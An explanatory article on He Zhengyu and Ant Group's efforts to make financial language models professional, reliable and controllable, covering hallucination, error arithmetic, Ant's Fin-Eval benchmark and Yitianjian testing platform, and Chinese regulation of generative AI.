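# He Zhengyu on trustworthy large language models for financial services

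## Who He Zhengyu is and why finance asks more of a language model

He Zhengyu (He is the family name) is a computer engineer who, as chief technology officer of Ant Group, took charge of the systems behind Alipay, the Chinese payment service. Ant also develops large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Some of these models are made for finance. Wang Xiaohang, a vice-president at Ant, presented one in 2023 at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a financial technology event in Shanghai, according to TelecomTV's *Ant Group's AI efforts build on its fintech heritage*. He Zhengyu and several colleagues think a bank, insurer or broker should ask more of such a model than an ordinary user asks of a chatbot.

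His background is in infrastructure. According to the World Economic Forum's undated profile *He Zhengyu*, he earned his first two degrees at the Beijing Institute of Technology and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech. At Ant he has worked on a "cloud-native" computing platform, meaning software that runs across many interchangeable servers so that the service continues if one fails. The platform's fifth generation serves about 1.3 billion users of Ant and its partners. He believes security and reliability have to be the core of a financial institution's technical infrastructure, because the business must keep running.

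The profile does not mention language models, and moving from payment systems to language models is a significant change. A payment system should respond the same way whenever it receives the same instruction, and when it breaks, it usually stops or returns an error code. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

He still held the post in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI isn't the rival, the person who masters it is* (2025), which covered his speech at an employers' summit in Singapore. It is unclear whether he still held it in late 2026. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, announced a reorganisation on 21 September 2026 that merged three business units into a new Alipay group. 郑's *吴敏芝出任新支付宝事业群总裁兼任蚂蚁CPO，蚂蚁加速押注智能体商业* (2026) described the merger and several changes among Ant's engineering teams but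 did not mention a chief technology officer.

### The argument and its three conditions

The argument is that a financial firm is responsible for what its systems tell customers and do with customers' money. A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, so fluency is no evidence that the model is fit for the work. The firm should therefore establish, before deploying the model, that it is professional, reliable and controllable for the task. If the model falls short on any of these, the firm should either not use it for the task or have a person check its output.

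Those three words summarise a position that several people at Ant have put in different ways, and are not a quotation from He Zhengyu. 李, 宫 and 唐 (2024), of Ant's research institute, come closest to them in *生成式AI在金融行业应用的现状、挑战与建议*, where they wrote that generative AI in finance still had to become more controllable, professional and secure. Tsinghua University, Ant and other bodies organised a July 2024 white paper around security, reliability and controllability, according to AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*. In Wallstreetcn's *Ant Group's Wang Lei* (2025), Wang Lei of Ant Digital Technologies, the group's business-technology arm, asked for rigour, professionalism and compliance, and put suppressing false output first. Security, which He Zhengyu stresses for infrastructure, is in two of these lists but not in the three-word summary.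 "Controllable" partly covers it, since limits on what a model may do also help defend against people who try to misuse it.

A professional model has the knowledge and reasoning that a qualified person in finance needs. Suppose a customer asks about a wealth-management product with a "performance benchmark" of 3.5%. In China that figure is a reference target. A model that describes it as a promised return makes a mistake that a trained adviser would not make.

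A reliable model gives correct and consistent results often enough for the task at hand. If a borrower asks what it will cost to repay a loan early, and the model answers 1,200 yuan in the morning and 1,500 in the afternoon, the model is unreliable even though one of the figures may be right. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model can give the same wrong figure every time.

A controllable model stays within set limits, which the firm enforces with tests, filters, permissions and human review, and it leaves a record that someone can check. Suppose that a firm has approved its assistant for general information only. A customer asks about an account balance and the assistant goes on to recommend a particular fund. The recommendation might even be a good one, but the firm never permitted it to give advice. For payments, Han Xinyi has described what control could look like: in a speech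 that GMT8 Press' *Ant Group CEO Han Xinyi* (2026) summarised, he said that a payment agent can stop at key points for confirmation and that the whole process can be traced and audited. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, spreadsheets or payments.)

### Why a language model hallucinates

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, define hallucinations as outputs that look logically consistent but contradict reality or deviate from context. The cause lies in how a model produces text. It works in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

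P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Basic training adjusts the model so that real text from its training data becomes more probable under this formula, which contains no term for truth. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, such as the currency of Japan, the likely continuation is also the true one. The two can differ for the redemption fee of one small fund, which may appear in the training data once or not at all. The model must still produce a next token after "the fund charges a redemption fee of", and it will give a high probability to a figure that is common among similar funds. It has not looked anything up, so it states that figure in the same assured style as everything else.

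Several things make this worse. Training data ends at some date, but fees, interest rates and rules keep changing. Later stages of training can reward guessing, because guessing is the better policy when a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, weighted by probability, which is one reason the same question can produce two different figures.

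A firm can connect the model to a search tool or paste the fund's prospectus into the request. This supplies the missing fact, but the model still generates the answer token by token and can still depart from the document. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish factual hallucination, which contradicts the world, from faithful hallucination, which departs from the source or instruction that the user gave. If the prospectus sets a fee for sales within seven days and the model's summary gives the period as thirty days, the summary is unfaithful. A faithful summary may still be factually wrong if, for example, it accurately reproduces last year's prospectus but the fee has changed since. When Jiang and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models on Chinese-language tasks, most were better at staying faithful to a source than at getting facts right.

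A firm can catch unfaithful answers fairly mechanically, by comparing the output with the source. But to catch factual errors, it first needs a trustworthy source that someone keeps up to date.

### The arithmetic of error

A model that answers a million questions a day with 99% accuracy gives 10,000 wrong answers a day. A million is a realistic figure for a company of Ant's size. Zheng put the consultations on Ant's health app at nearly 20 million a day, and 99% accuracy at that volume would mean almost 200,000 wrong answers.

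Accuracy also falls as a task gets longer. If an agent needs ten correct steps in a row, each succeeds with probability p, and a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the agent completes the task correctly with probability p¹⁰. This is about 60% when each step is 95% reliable and about 90% when each is 99% reliable. To complete 99% of its ten-step tasks correctly, the agent needs about 99.9% reliability at every step.

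Errors at different steps are often not independent. An agent that picks the wrong fund at step two will probably fetch the wrong price at step three, and a badly scanned statement may cause errors in several steps at once. Per-step accuracy then gives only a range for the accuracy of the whole task. If each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, the share of failed tasks can be anywhere from 5%, if the failures all occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if they never overlap.

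| Accuracy of each step | All ten succeed, if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

So clustering of errors helps the overall success rate, but it also makes the daily number of errors vary more. With a million independent answers at 99% accuracy, the standard deviation is about 100, and nearly every day has between 9,700 and 10,300 errors. If the questions instead come in a thousand groups of a thousand, and the model gets each group wholly right or wholly wrong, as might happen when it has a wrong fee for one popular product, the average is still 10,000 but the standard deviation rises to about 3,150. On a bad day, the firm misinforms many thousands of people about the same few products.

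A checker can reduce these errors. It could be a second model, a rule that recalculates every figure, or a member of staff. If it catches 80% of an agent's errors at each step and the firm can correct them, each step's success rate rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance that ten independent steps all succeed rises from 60% to 90%. A checker that catches 90% of the errors in the million daily answers would reduce them from 10,000 to 1,000. A second, equally good checker would leave 100, provided it misses different errors. Two models trained on similar data may well miss the same ones, in which case the second adds little.

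Checkers also stop correct answers. If the checker that catches 90% of errors also wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, it holds back 19,800 correct answers a day along with 9,000 errors, so more than two thirds of what it holds back needs no correction. At two minutes per answer, human review would take 960 hours a day, or 120 eight-hour shifts. A firm can have people review only some of a model's work, and has to choose which parts.

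### What an error costs in finance

The accuracy a firm needs from a model depends on how much a mistake costs. If a right answer saves the firm an amount b and a wrong one costs the firm or its customer an amount L, the model breaks even at an error rate of b/(b + L). When a right answer saves 2 yuan of staff time and a wrong one wastes 20 yuan of someone's time, the break-even rate is about 9%. If a wrong answer costs 2,000 yuan, the rate falls to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show how a model accurate enough to chat about saving habits can be far too inaccurate to move a customer's savings.

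In finance, L is large partly because an error can move money. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad film recommendation, but a transfer to the wrong account may be hard to reverse. 郑 reported that Alipay had handled 300 million AI payments. No error rate accompanied the figure, but if one in every 100,000 payments were wrong, there would be 3,000 wrong payments.

Financial advice is difficult in a different way because it has to suit the client. A model can describe an equity fund accurately, but recommending that fund to a retired person who needs the money next year can be harmful. Securities regulators in most large markets require firms to consider a client's means and risk tolerance before recommending a product. A model given only the question lacks that information, however much it has learned about finance.

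A financial firm may also have to explain a decision afterwards to a customer, an auditor or a court. A lender that rejects an application, for example, may have to give its reasons. A language model will produce reasons on request, but these are more generated text and may not match the computation that led to the output. Running the question again may not even reproduce the answer. The firm can explain the decision better if it has stored the request, the documents the model received, the model version and the name of whoever approved the result. In its release launching a finance model, Ant Group (2026) says financial work depends on "auditable outputs" as well as trustworthy sources, consistent definitions and accurate calculations.

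People make mistakes too, so it is fair to compare a model's average performance with that of a firm's staff rather than with perfection, and a model that did better on average might deserve the work. But a single model that serves every customer can repeat the same mistake until somebody notices, whereas a thousand advisers mostly make different mistakes, which a colleague or supervisor may catch one at a time.

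Financial firms have acted much as the break-even calculation would predict. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reported that banks in China use AI mostly for peripheral work in customer service and document handling. Cao Gang, who runs financial AI products at Ant Digital Technologies, told the site that agents were far rarer in marketing, risk control and sales. Cao has products to sell for those uses, and fear of error is only one of the reasons given for the difference. Hardware is also expensive, and retail banking alone has more than ten broad areas and over a hundred narrower ones, each with its own problems for a model to handle.

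## 2023: Ant's first financial model and the case for special training

Ant built its first finance model for wealth management and insurance, where a wrong answer can be expensive. It presented the model on 8 September 2023 at the Bund conference, along with two assistants that run on it. Zhixiaobao 2.0 helps consumers by analysing markets, reviewing their portfolios and suggesting how to divide their savings among types of asset. Zhixiaozhu 1.0 is for finance professionals, such as investment advisers and claims specialists. According to Ant Group (2023), the project began at the end of 2022, and both assistants were still in closed tests when the company announced them.

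Several other Chinese companies showed finance models at the same conference, including Du Xiaoman, part of the search company Baidu, and the financial software firm Hundsun. 环球网's *外滩大会观察* (2023) cited a count of 116 Chinese models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 18 of them for finance.

### Three stages of training

Ant started with its own general model, trained on more than a trillion tokens of general text. It trained the model further on hundreds of billions of tokens from Chinese financial documents, then on more than 600,000 instructions from over 300 real business uses. Ant's announcement does not include the model's size and has little detail on method, but most developers run these stages in much the same way.

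The first stage is next-token training on ordinary text. For each token, the training program computes a loss, −log P(token | text so far), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is 1.61 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave it 0.8. From a trillion tokens, a model learns grammar, common facts, some arithmetic and how to follow a long passage, and it needs these to make sense of a customer's message.

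The second stage uses the same loss on different text. A "waiting period" usually means any time spent waiting, but in a health insurance policy it is the time after purchase during which the insurer will not pay for a new illness. A model trained on thousands of policies gives the insurance meaning a high probability whenever the surrounding text is about insurance. This stage also helps with rare facts, such as a small fund's redemption fee, because the training text includes more of the documents that contain them, but those facts still go out of date.

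If the financial text came to 200 billion tokens, it would be about a sixth of the model's training text. Heavy training on one kind of text can weaken what a model learned from other kinds, so developers often mix in some general text.

A model fresh from the second stage knows a lot about finance but may respond to a question by writing three more questions, since lists of questions are common in documents. The third stage teaches it to do what a user asks. Each example pairs an instruction with a good answer, and the loss usually counts only the answer:

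loss = −Σ log P(answer token | instruction, earlier answer tokens)

Ant's figures work out at roughly 2,000 examples per business use, far fewer than in the first two stages. *大模型在金融领域的应用技术与安全白皮书* (2024), a Chinese white paper on language models in finance, explains that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset can improve a model's performance in a particular field. The examples can also include replies that add a risk warning or decline to promise a return. This makes such replies more likely, but the formula does not rule out replies that omit the warning or promise a return.

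Ant said its general model could use a cluster of up to 10,000 graphics processors of different kinds, and that training on a thousand of them used 40% of their theoretical computing capacity. Those figures bear on cost but don't measure whether the model's answers are right. Wang Lei of Ant Digital Technologies said in a talk covered by Wallstreetcn in December 2025 that open base models had cut the number of processors needed for special training from about ten thousand to hundreds. Ant still works in a similar way. Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin* explains that the company made its 2026 finance model by continuing to train a general one on financial data.

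### Fin-Eval and the exam questions

Ant's main evidence for the 2023 model came from Fin-Eval, a benchmark that Ant wrote. Fin-Eval has 28 types of financial task in five areas: cognition, generation, domain knowledge, professional thinking and compliance. Ant said its model beat general models in all five areas, and beat the industry average on tasks such as extracting the views in research reports, recognising what a customer wants and reasoning about financial events. The announcement contains no Fin-Eval scores and does not name the models used for comparison.

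It does give one accuracy figure for Zhixiaobao 2.0, which recognised financial intentions correctly 95% of the time. Suppose a customer writes, "My bond fund has fallen for three weeks, what now?" This could be a request for an explanation, for advice or for help with selling. At 95% accuracy, the assistant misreads one such message in 20 and answers a question the customer did not ask. The harm depends on which intentions it confuses, and an average doesn't show that. Explaining a fund's fall to someone who wanted to sell wastes a minute, but starting a sale for someone who wanted an explanation could lose the customer money.

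Fin-Eval is useful to Ant because Ant knows what its customers ask and can run the same tasks on each new version of its model to see whether an update has broken something. Ant also made the benchmark public, so outsiders can run it on other models and look for bad questions.

Fin-Eval is weaker evidence that Ant's model was better than its rivals. Two equally good models would each come out ahead on about 14 of the 28 task types, so a few named wins mean little without the other results. Ant's model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five areas against an equally good rival, if the areas are independent. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem than luck. Ant chose them itself, probably from the same kinds of business use that supplied its training instructions, and a model that has practised extracting views from research reports should do well when tested on that. The comparison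 is fair for a firm that wants the same task done, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a request that nobody at Ant thought of.

A benchmark of ordinary size also can't rule out rare errors. If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it answers n questions without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an e of about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. A perfect score on 1,000 compliance questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong answers a day if the model answers a million questions. In the earlier example where a mistake cost 2,000 yuan, the model broke even at an error rate of about 0.1%. To show that a model was that accurate, a firm would need to test it on about 3,000 questions without a single mistake, and the questions would have to resemble those its customers ask.

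According to *外滩大会助力上海建设具有全球竞争力的金融科技中心* (金 and 杨, 2023), Ant's model had also passed tests that Ant did not write the questions for by the end of August 2023. The questions came from China's professional exams for securities staff, insurance staff, physicians and pharmacists. The medical questions are relevant to financial services because health insurance claims depend on diagnoses and drugs.

Exam questions test domain knowledge, and the examiners had no reason to favour Ant's model. But old papers and their answers circulate widely, so a model may have been trained on them. A 60% pass mark also means a candidate can pass with 40% of the answers wrong. That is tolerable for a trainee who will work under supervision and can show good sense in other ways. A pass is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a trainee, because the examiners assumed that candidates would not invent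 a fund or forget the client's age halfway through a conversation.

Ant said the investment research version of Zhixiaozhu could extract the logic and views from more than 100 reports and news items a day for each analyst, and reason about the causes of more than 40 financial events, according to *考霸”现身，会否搅动金融业“一池春水* (2023), an article in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报. The article describes the work as high quality but gives no error rate. An analyst is unlikely to check 100 extracts a day against the originals, so the firm would have to check a sample.

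### Wang Xiaohang's case for special training

At the launch, Wang Xiaohang, who led the finance model, argued that it was needed because general models are hard to apply in a particular industry. He said a model can bring real value to finance only if it has language ability, domain knowledge, domain expertise and security, and that these four are also the main difficulties in building one. A model with domain knowledge can define a waiting period, but it needs expertise to read a claim, notice that the diagnosis came eight days after the policy began and see that the insurer may not have to pay.

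Of the four preconditions, expertise best supports Wang's argument for special training, because a specialist's way of working through a claim is hard to write down in full, and a model can learn some of it from thousands of worked examples. The case is weaker for the other three. Language ability comes mostly from the general stage of training, and security depends heavily on filters and permissions outside the model. A firm can supply much of the domain knowledge by giving a general model the right documents, which also solves the problem of outdated facts.

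Wang said Ant had combined language models with domain knowledge and industry services, so good results in Ant's own products could come as much from the surrounding system as from the training. Testing Ant's general model and its finance model with the same documents, tools and questions would isolate the effect of the financial training. Ant's announcement includes no such comparison.

Many in the industry held similar views. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, Tang Daosheng of Tencent said general models could solve 70% to 80% of the problems across a hundred settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them (文汇报, 2023). Tencent, like Ant, sells models to companies, so Tang also had a commercial interest in this view. Lyu Zhongtao, chief information officer of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, was closer to being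 a customer. He said in CGTN's *Bund Summit* (2023) that finance requires high precision, controllability and security, and that large models were not yet fully mature. These requirements are close to the three conditions of professional, reliable and controllable, but Lyu drew a more cautious conclusion from them than Wang did.

Xu Dongliang, Du Xiaoman's chief technology officer, told 文汇报 that large models are hard to update, while finance depends on current information. He proposed that technology companies supply a general or financial model, and that each institution train it further on its own data and run it privately. This gets the model closer to the institution's business but makes updating harder, because each added round of training has to be redone when products or rules change.

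Wang was more ambitious, and thought every key function in the chain of financial business was worth redoing with language models. Cao (2023) reported in *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group unveils own AI large language model* that he also said Ant's "entire financial business has quickly switched to the LLM paradigm". Both of the new assistants were still in closed tests, so he can only have been describing Ant's development work, not what most of its customers were using. Martyn Warwick, the editor of TelecomTV, called language models a "very immature and problematic technology". He asked what could possibly go wrong after listing what Zhixiaozhu would do, including verifying insurance claims.

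No statement by He Zhengyu (何征宇) about language models at WAIC or the Bund conference in 2023 has been found in Chinese or English. Colleagues spoke for Ant on the subject. 环球网's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0”* (2023) reports that Li Junkui, a head of technology in Ant's security group, presented a tool for testing models at WAIC on 7 July. Peng's *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs* (2023) reports that Eric Jing, Ant's chairman and chief executive, described a plan on the main stage of the Bund conference to build foundation models and derive industry models from them. The 2023 argument for special training is therefore Wang's, and no evidence shows how far He agreed with it at the time.

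### The filing that Zhixiaobao 2.0 needed

Ant had tested Zhixiaobao 2.0 for about six months by the time of the conference but could not yet offer it to the public. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* had taken effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This is probably why Ant mentioned regulatory approval for Zhixiaobao 2.0, its consumer assistant, but only further closed tests for Zhixiaozhu.

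The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, called algorithm filing and security assessment the core regulatory requirements for generative AI services. They also reported that, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, saying they lacked the licences required in China.

The Chinese term for the procedure, 备案, means "filing", but English-language reports usually call it approval, and in practice it works much like one. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, explains that a provincial internet office forwards a company's application to the national office, which publishes a number for each model that passes. A company that builds a service on someone else's filed model can use a simpler registration.

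The measures require some of what Wang and Lyu wanted. Providers must take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, must improve the truth and accuracy of their training data, and are responsible for the content as its producers. Providers must also explain where the data came from and how the algorithm works if inspectors ask. But the measures set no minimum accuracy for models and do not mention finance, and none of the seven bodies that issued them is a financial regulator. Under Article 23, providers must still obtain any permit that other laws require, so passing the filing does not give a model the right to offer investment advice.

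China approved a first batch of generative AI services in August 2023, according to Financial Planning's *Ant unveils AI language model for wealth management, insurance*. On 6 November, Ant announced that its general model, Bailing, had passed the regulatory filing. Jiang, in *Ant Group gets green light from Beijing to release new AI products*, reported that Ant could now release products built on Bailing to the public and planned several, but gave no dates and did not name Zhixiaobao 2.0. Bailing is probably the general model behind the finance model, since DoNews' *蚂蚁百灵* describes it as trained on about a trillion tokens, the same scale as the general text in Ant's September announcement. If so, the authorities cleared the base model in November, and little can be inferred from their decision about the financial training on top of it. Ant later used the Zhixiaobao name for a general consumer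 app, which it launched at the 2024 Bund conference (Ant Group, 2024).

The filing system is still in use, and another 48 generative AI services completed their filings in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A later national standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets security requirements for training data, models and safeguards in generative AI services, but has no separate chapter for finance.

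## 2024: Testing and controls before release

### He Zhengyu's talk in Hong Kong

He Zhengyu spoke publicly about AI safety on 27 March 2024 in Hong Kong, at the first Fortune Innovation Forum, Fortune magazine's two-day conference for business leaders. He said Ant had started with payments and that "we deal with people's money, so safety and security are in our DNA". The only account of the talk found so far is a short article, PG's *Breaking the AI Accessibility Barrier* (2024). According to the article, he said Ant rigorously tests all its AI products on Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), a platform it built itself, and also puts them through a technology ethics review.

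PG describes this as a combination of technology and human oversight, but doesn't explain who does the review, what they look at or whether they can stop a launch. If they can't, the oversight is weak. The passage about testing is a paraphrase, so "all" may be PG's word.

A payments company can find a missing yuan by comparing its ledger with the bank's every evening. Ant had no equivalent record for checking a model's explanation of why a bond fund fell, so it needed other ways to find errors.

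He also said AI should be for everyone. PG's example is a feature in the Alipay app that used Bailing, Ant's general model, to put users into scenes from classic films. It drew more than 600 million visits in 12 days over the 2024 Chinese New Year, an average of about 580 a second. This is good evidence that Ant can run a model for a very large number of people, but it is little evidence of accuracy, since mistakes in a film scene don't cost anyone money.

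He Zhengyu compared the AI of the time to a teenager, able to do remarkable things but dependent on existing knowledge. He expected AI to start producing new knowledge and discoveries by itself before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. "The journey towards AGI is a marathon, not a 100-meter dash," he said, and called for steady work and investment.

No other statement by He about language models in 2024 has turned up. Ant's speaker on trustworthy models at WAIC in July was Wang Weiqiang, chief scientist of its security lab. AntTech's *2024 Inclusion·Bund Conference Forum* does not name He among the prominent speakers at the Bund conference's main session on language models that September.

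### How Yitianjian works

AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large‑Model Security* summarises a conference speech in Guangzhou in which Wang described the platform in more detail. The platform has two parts, Yijian 2.0, which tests a model before release, and Tianjian, which works while customers are using it. Yijian 2.0 generates tens of thousands of test inputs a day, including attempts to provoke improper responses, and scans the model's responses for faults. Tianjian compares each customer question with a store of known risks and filters content that is harmful, reveals private data or breaks rules.

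A white paper by Ant's security lab, a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security lists four areas that such tests should cover. According to AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released*, they are ethics, privacy, factual accuracy and robustness (whether the model behaves properly under attack or when the input changes slightly). Testers can either score a model on fixed measures or attack it and see which attacks succeed.

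Running many tests helps find rare faults. By the same arithmetic as for Fin-Eval, 30,000 inputs have about a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects one input in 10,000. But if no input resembles the situation that causes the fault, the platform has no chance of finding it, however many tests it runs. For example, if a fund company changes its fee rules in May, a test bank from April contains no question that depends on the change, so the model can pass every test while giving customers the old fee. Tianjian's filters have a similar weakness, because a wrong fee does not resemble abuse or a leaked account number.

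By July 2024 more than 20 outside institutions were using Yitianjian. Ant hasn't published the figures a bank would most want before adopting it, such as the share of faults the tests miss or the share of harmless questions the filters block.

There is an outside result for a related Ant product. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, gave its top rating to Ant's detector of AI-generated images, video and audio, with an F1 score of 0.99, as AntTech's *Ant Group's AIGC Security Detection System Earns Top Rating* reports. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags:

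F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.99 is excellent, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common fakes are. A detector that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items scores 0.99 on a test that is half fakes. If only one upload in 1,000 is fake, a million uploads produce 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so more than 90% of the alarms are false. A test of fake pictures also doesn't measure whether Ant's assistants answer financial questions correctly.

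### The framework of September 2024

Getting a fee right depends largely on what the firm builds around the model. Ant and CAICT published a report on this, the *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report*, at the Bund conference on 5 September 2024. It lists four requirements for fields such as finance and healthcare: professionalism, controllability, authenticity and security. Wang Aihua, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, called the framework an initial exploration.

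The same four requirements appear in the later and much more detailed *大模型金融领域可信应用参考框架* (2025), a voluntary standard that Ant proposed and a financial technology alliance in Beijing published. It defines authenticity as factual content that is accurate and traceable to a trusted source, which covers much of what "reliable" means. It argues that improving the model can't eliminate hallucination, so firms should stop pursuing a perfect model and surround an imperfect one with fixed procedures and checks, much as pilots and surgeons use checklists.

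Suppose a customer asks, "What will it cost me to sell 10,000 yuan of this fund today?" Under the standard, an assistant could handle the question like this:

1. A filter checks the message for attacks and for requests outside the service's scope.
2. The system works out what the customer wants and loads a written procedure for that task. Ordinary program code fixes the order of the steps, and the language model gets only the parts that need language.
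3. The system looks up the fund's fee table in a vetted knowledge base, where each entry leads back to an original document, and retrieves the customer's purchase date.
4. A calculator from an approved list of tools works out the fee. If the fund charges 1.5% on units held for less than seven days and the customer bought five days ago, the fee is 150 yuan.
5. The model receives these facts and writes a reply.
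6. The system compares the reply with the facts. If the reply gives 1,500 yuan, the system asks the model again and points out the mistake. After repeated failures it switches to a simpler method, such as a fixed template, or sends the case and its full history to a member of staff.
7. A second filter removes private data, adds any risk warning the rules require and tones down absolute claims.
8. The system records every step in a log that nobody can quietly alter.

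The model doesn't have to recall the fee or do the arithmetic, which removes two common sources of hallucination. Errors can still enter earlier. If the knowledge base holds last year's fee table, the calculator will use it and the check in step 6 will pass the result. If the system misreads the request in step 2, as Ant's 2023 assistant did about one time in 20, it may carry out the wrong procedure without any error in the later steps. The standard recommends asking the customer to clarify an ambiguous request and getting explicit consent before a high-risk operation.

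The approach relies on the idea that checking an answer is usually much easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. The 150-yuan fee is also much easier to check than to work out, but this is much less true of advice. To check whether an equity fund suits a retired customer, a reviewer has to look into her finances and plans, which is most of the adviser's job.

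For answers that no simple rule can check, the standard suggests asking several models and comparing their replies, or working backwards from an answer to see whether it leads to the original question. A reply that quotes an outdated fee could still pass both checks.

Retrying also works better when a model's errors are random than when it repeats them. Assume a model is right 90% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 2% of right ones. If each attempt is independent, about 99% of the answers that pass are right, and only one question in 800 fails three times and goes to a person. If the model instead always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, in slightly different words each time, and the checker's misses are random, customers get a wrong answer to 1% of questions with one attempt and 2.7% with up to three. The rate rises because the checker can miss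 the error on any attempt. A firm should therefore find out why an answer failed before it allows many retries.

Human review also has limits. According to AntTech's *DKCF Trustworthy Framework for Large Model Applications and AI Security Practices*, Ant security researcher Zhong Zhenyu cited a 2023 medical study in a talk that August. In the study, AI assistance improved diagnoses only a little, and biased models could make them worse. A reviewer who first sees a confident wrong answer may do worse than one who works without the model. The 2025 standard also lets each firm decide whether to include human approval in a procedure.

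Ant's main financial example from 2024 is its assistant Zhixiaobao. According to AntTech's summary, the white paper that Ant and Tsinghua University presented at WAIC describes controls on the assistant's training, answers and conversations with users, as well as a risk assessment and checks that its answers are consistent. The summary gives no error rates with or without these controls, so it doesn't show how much they helped. Zhong said Ant had used similar methods to process billions of its own security logs a day with minimal hallucination, but the account of his talk gives no hallucination rate.

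The industry's hopes for accuracy at the time were modest by financial standards. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, said at the Bund conference that AI could turn from an assistant into a productive force if error rates fell to single-digit percentages (文汇报, 2024). An error rate of 9% might do for drafting marketing copy, but it is about 90 times the acceptable rate in the earlier example, where a mistake costs 2,000 yuan.

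### Ant's interest in the results

Ant builds the products, writes many of the tests, decides what counts as a pass and chooses which results to publish. This can produce flattering results even if everyone involved is honest. If ten versions of a model each have a true error rate of 1% and take a test of 1,000 questions, they will get ten wrong on average, but the luckiest version will typically get only five or six wrong. If the firm releases that version and quotes its score, the quoted error rate will be almost half below the true one. A new set of questions from someone outside the firm would correct this.

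Ant also has good reasons to find its own faults, because a payment company that loses customers' money has to deal with refunds, regulators and bad publicity. This incentive is strongest for payments, where the loss is visible and easy to trace. It is weaker for investment advice, because a customer who buys an unsuitable fund may blame the market.

Ant has responded to the problem by taking part in outside standards work. It hosted a national AI standards conference in April 2024, according to AntTech's *Highlights of the 2024 National Standards Committee AI Sub‑Committee Conference Week*. Its experts also worked with experts from Microsoft, Google and Meta on a supply-chain security standard, according to AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security*. Involving rivals makes it harder for one company to write rules that suit only itself. Even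 so, Ant is helping to write the standards it cites, and CAICT, which rated Ant's detector, also co-wrote the 2024 framework with Ant. At least three of the 26 organisations that drafted the 2025 finance standard are Ant companies.

A standard also has little effect unless someone checks that firms follow it. The 2025 finance standard phrases nearly all its provisions as recommendations. China's national standard for generative AI has more authority. But in *Cybersecurity Technology*, translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, thought it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures were, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

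Independent testing would be more convincing, and the tools for it are improving. According to the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE, 2026), two Shanghai industry associations issued a guide to evaluating finance models in December 2024, and a local company released a set of test questions alongside it. A year later, financial associations in Sichuan and Chongqing issued their own guide, *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025). The University of Hong Kong's hallucination tests are a good example of how to report results, because Jiang and colleagues published the finding that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones by a clear margin.

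In July 2026, Ant's AI security lab released the code of SingGuard-NSFA, a newer set of controls for agents (Ant Group, 2026). Outside researchers can now attack these controls themselves and publish which attacks succeed. No independent audit of Yitianjian or of Ant's ethics review has been found.

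## From 2025: finance models tested against general models

He Zhengyu's public remarks in 2025 were about general AI. At the employers' summit in Singapore that The Straits Times covered in November, he told some 300 people that they would lose out to people who had mastered AI, not to AI itself. He was leading his team to "focus 200 per cent on AI", especially AGI, and admitted that Ant had worked on foundation models before ChatGPT became famous but had not expected them to matter so much.

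A month earlier, Ant had released Ling-1T, a general model with a trillion parameters. NetEase, a Chinese news portal, described He Zhengyu as the leader of the team behind it. In Ant Group's announcement (2025), he said that AGI "should be a public good". The announcement covers coding, mathematics and logical reasoning, but not finance.

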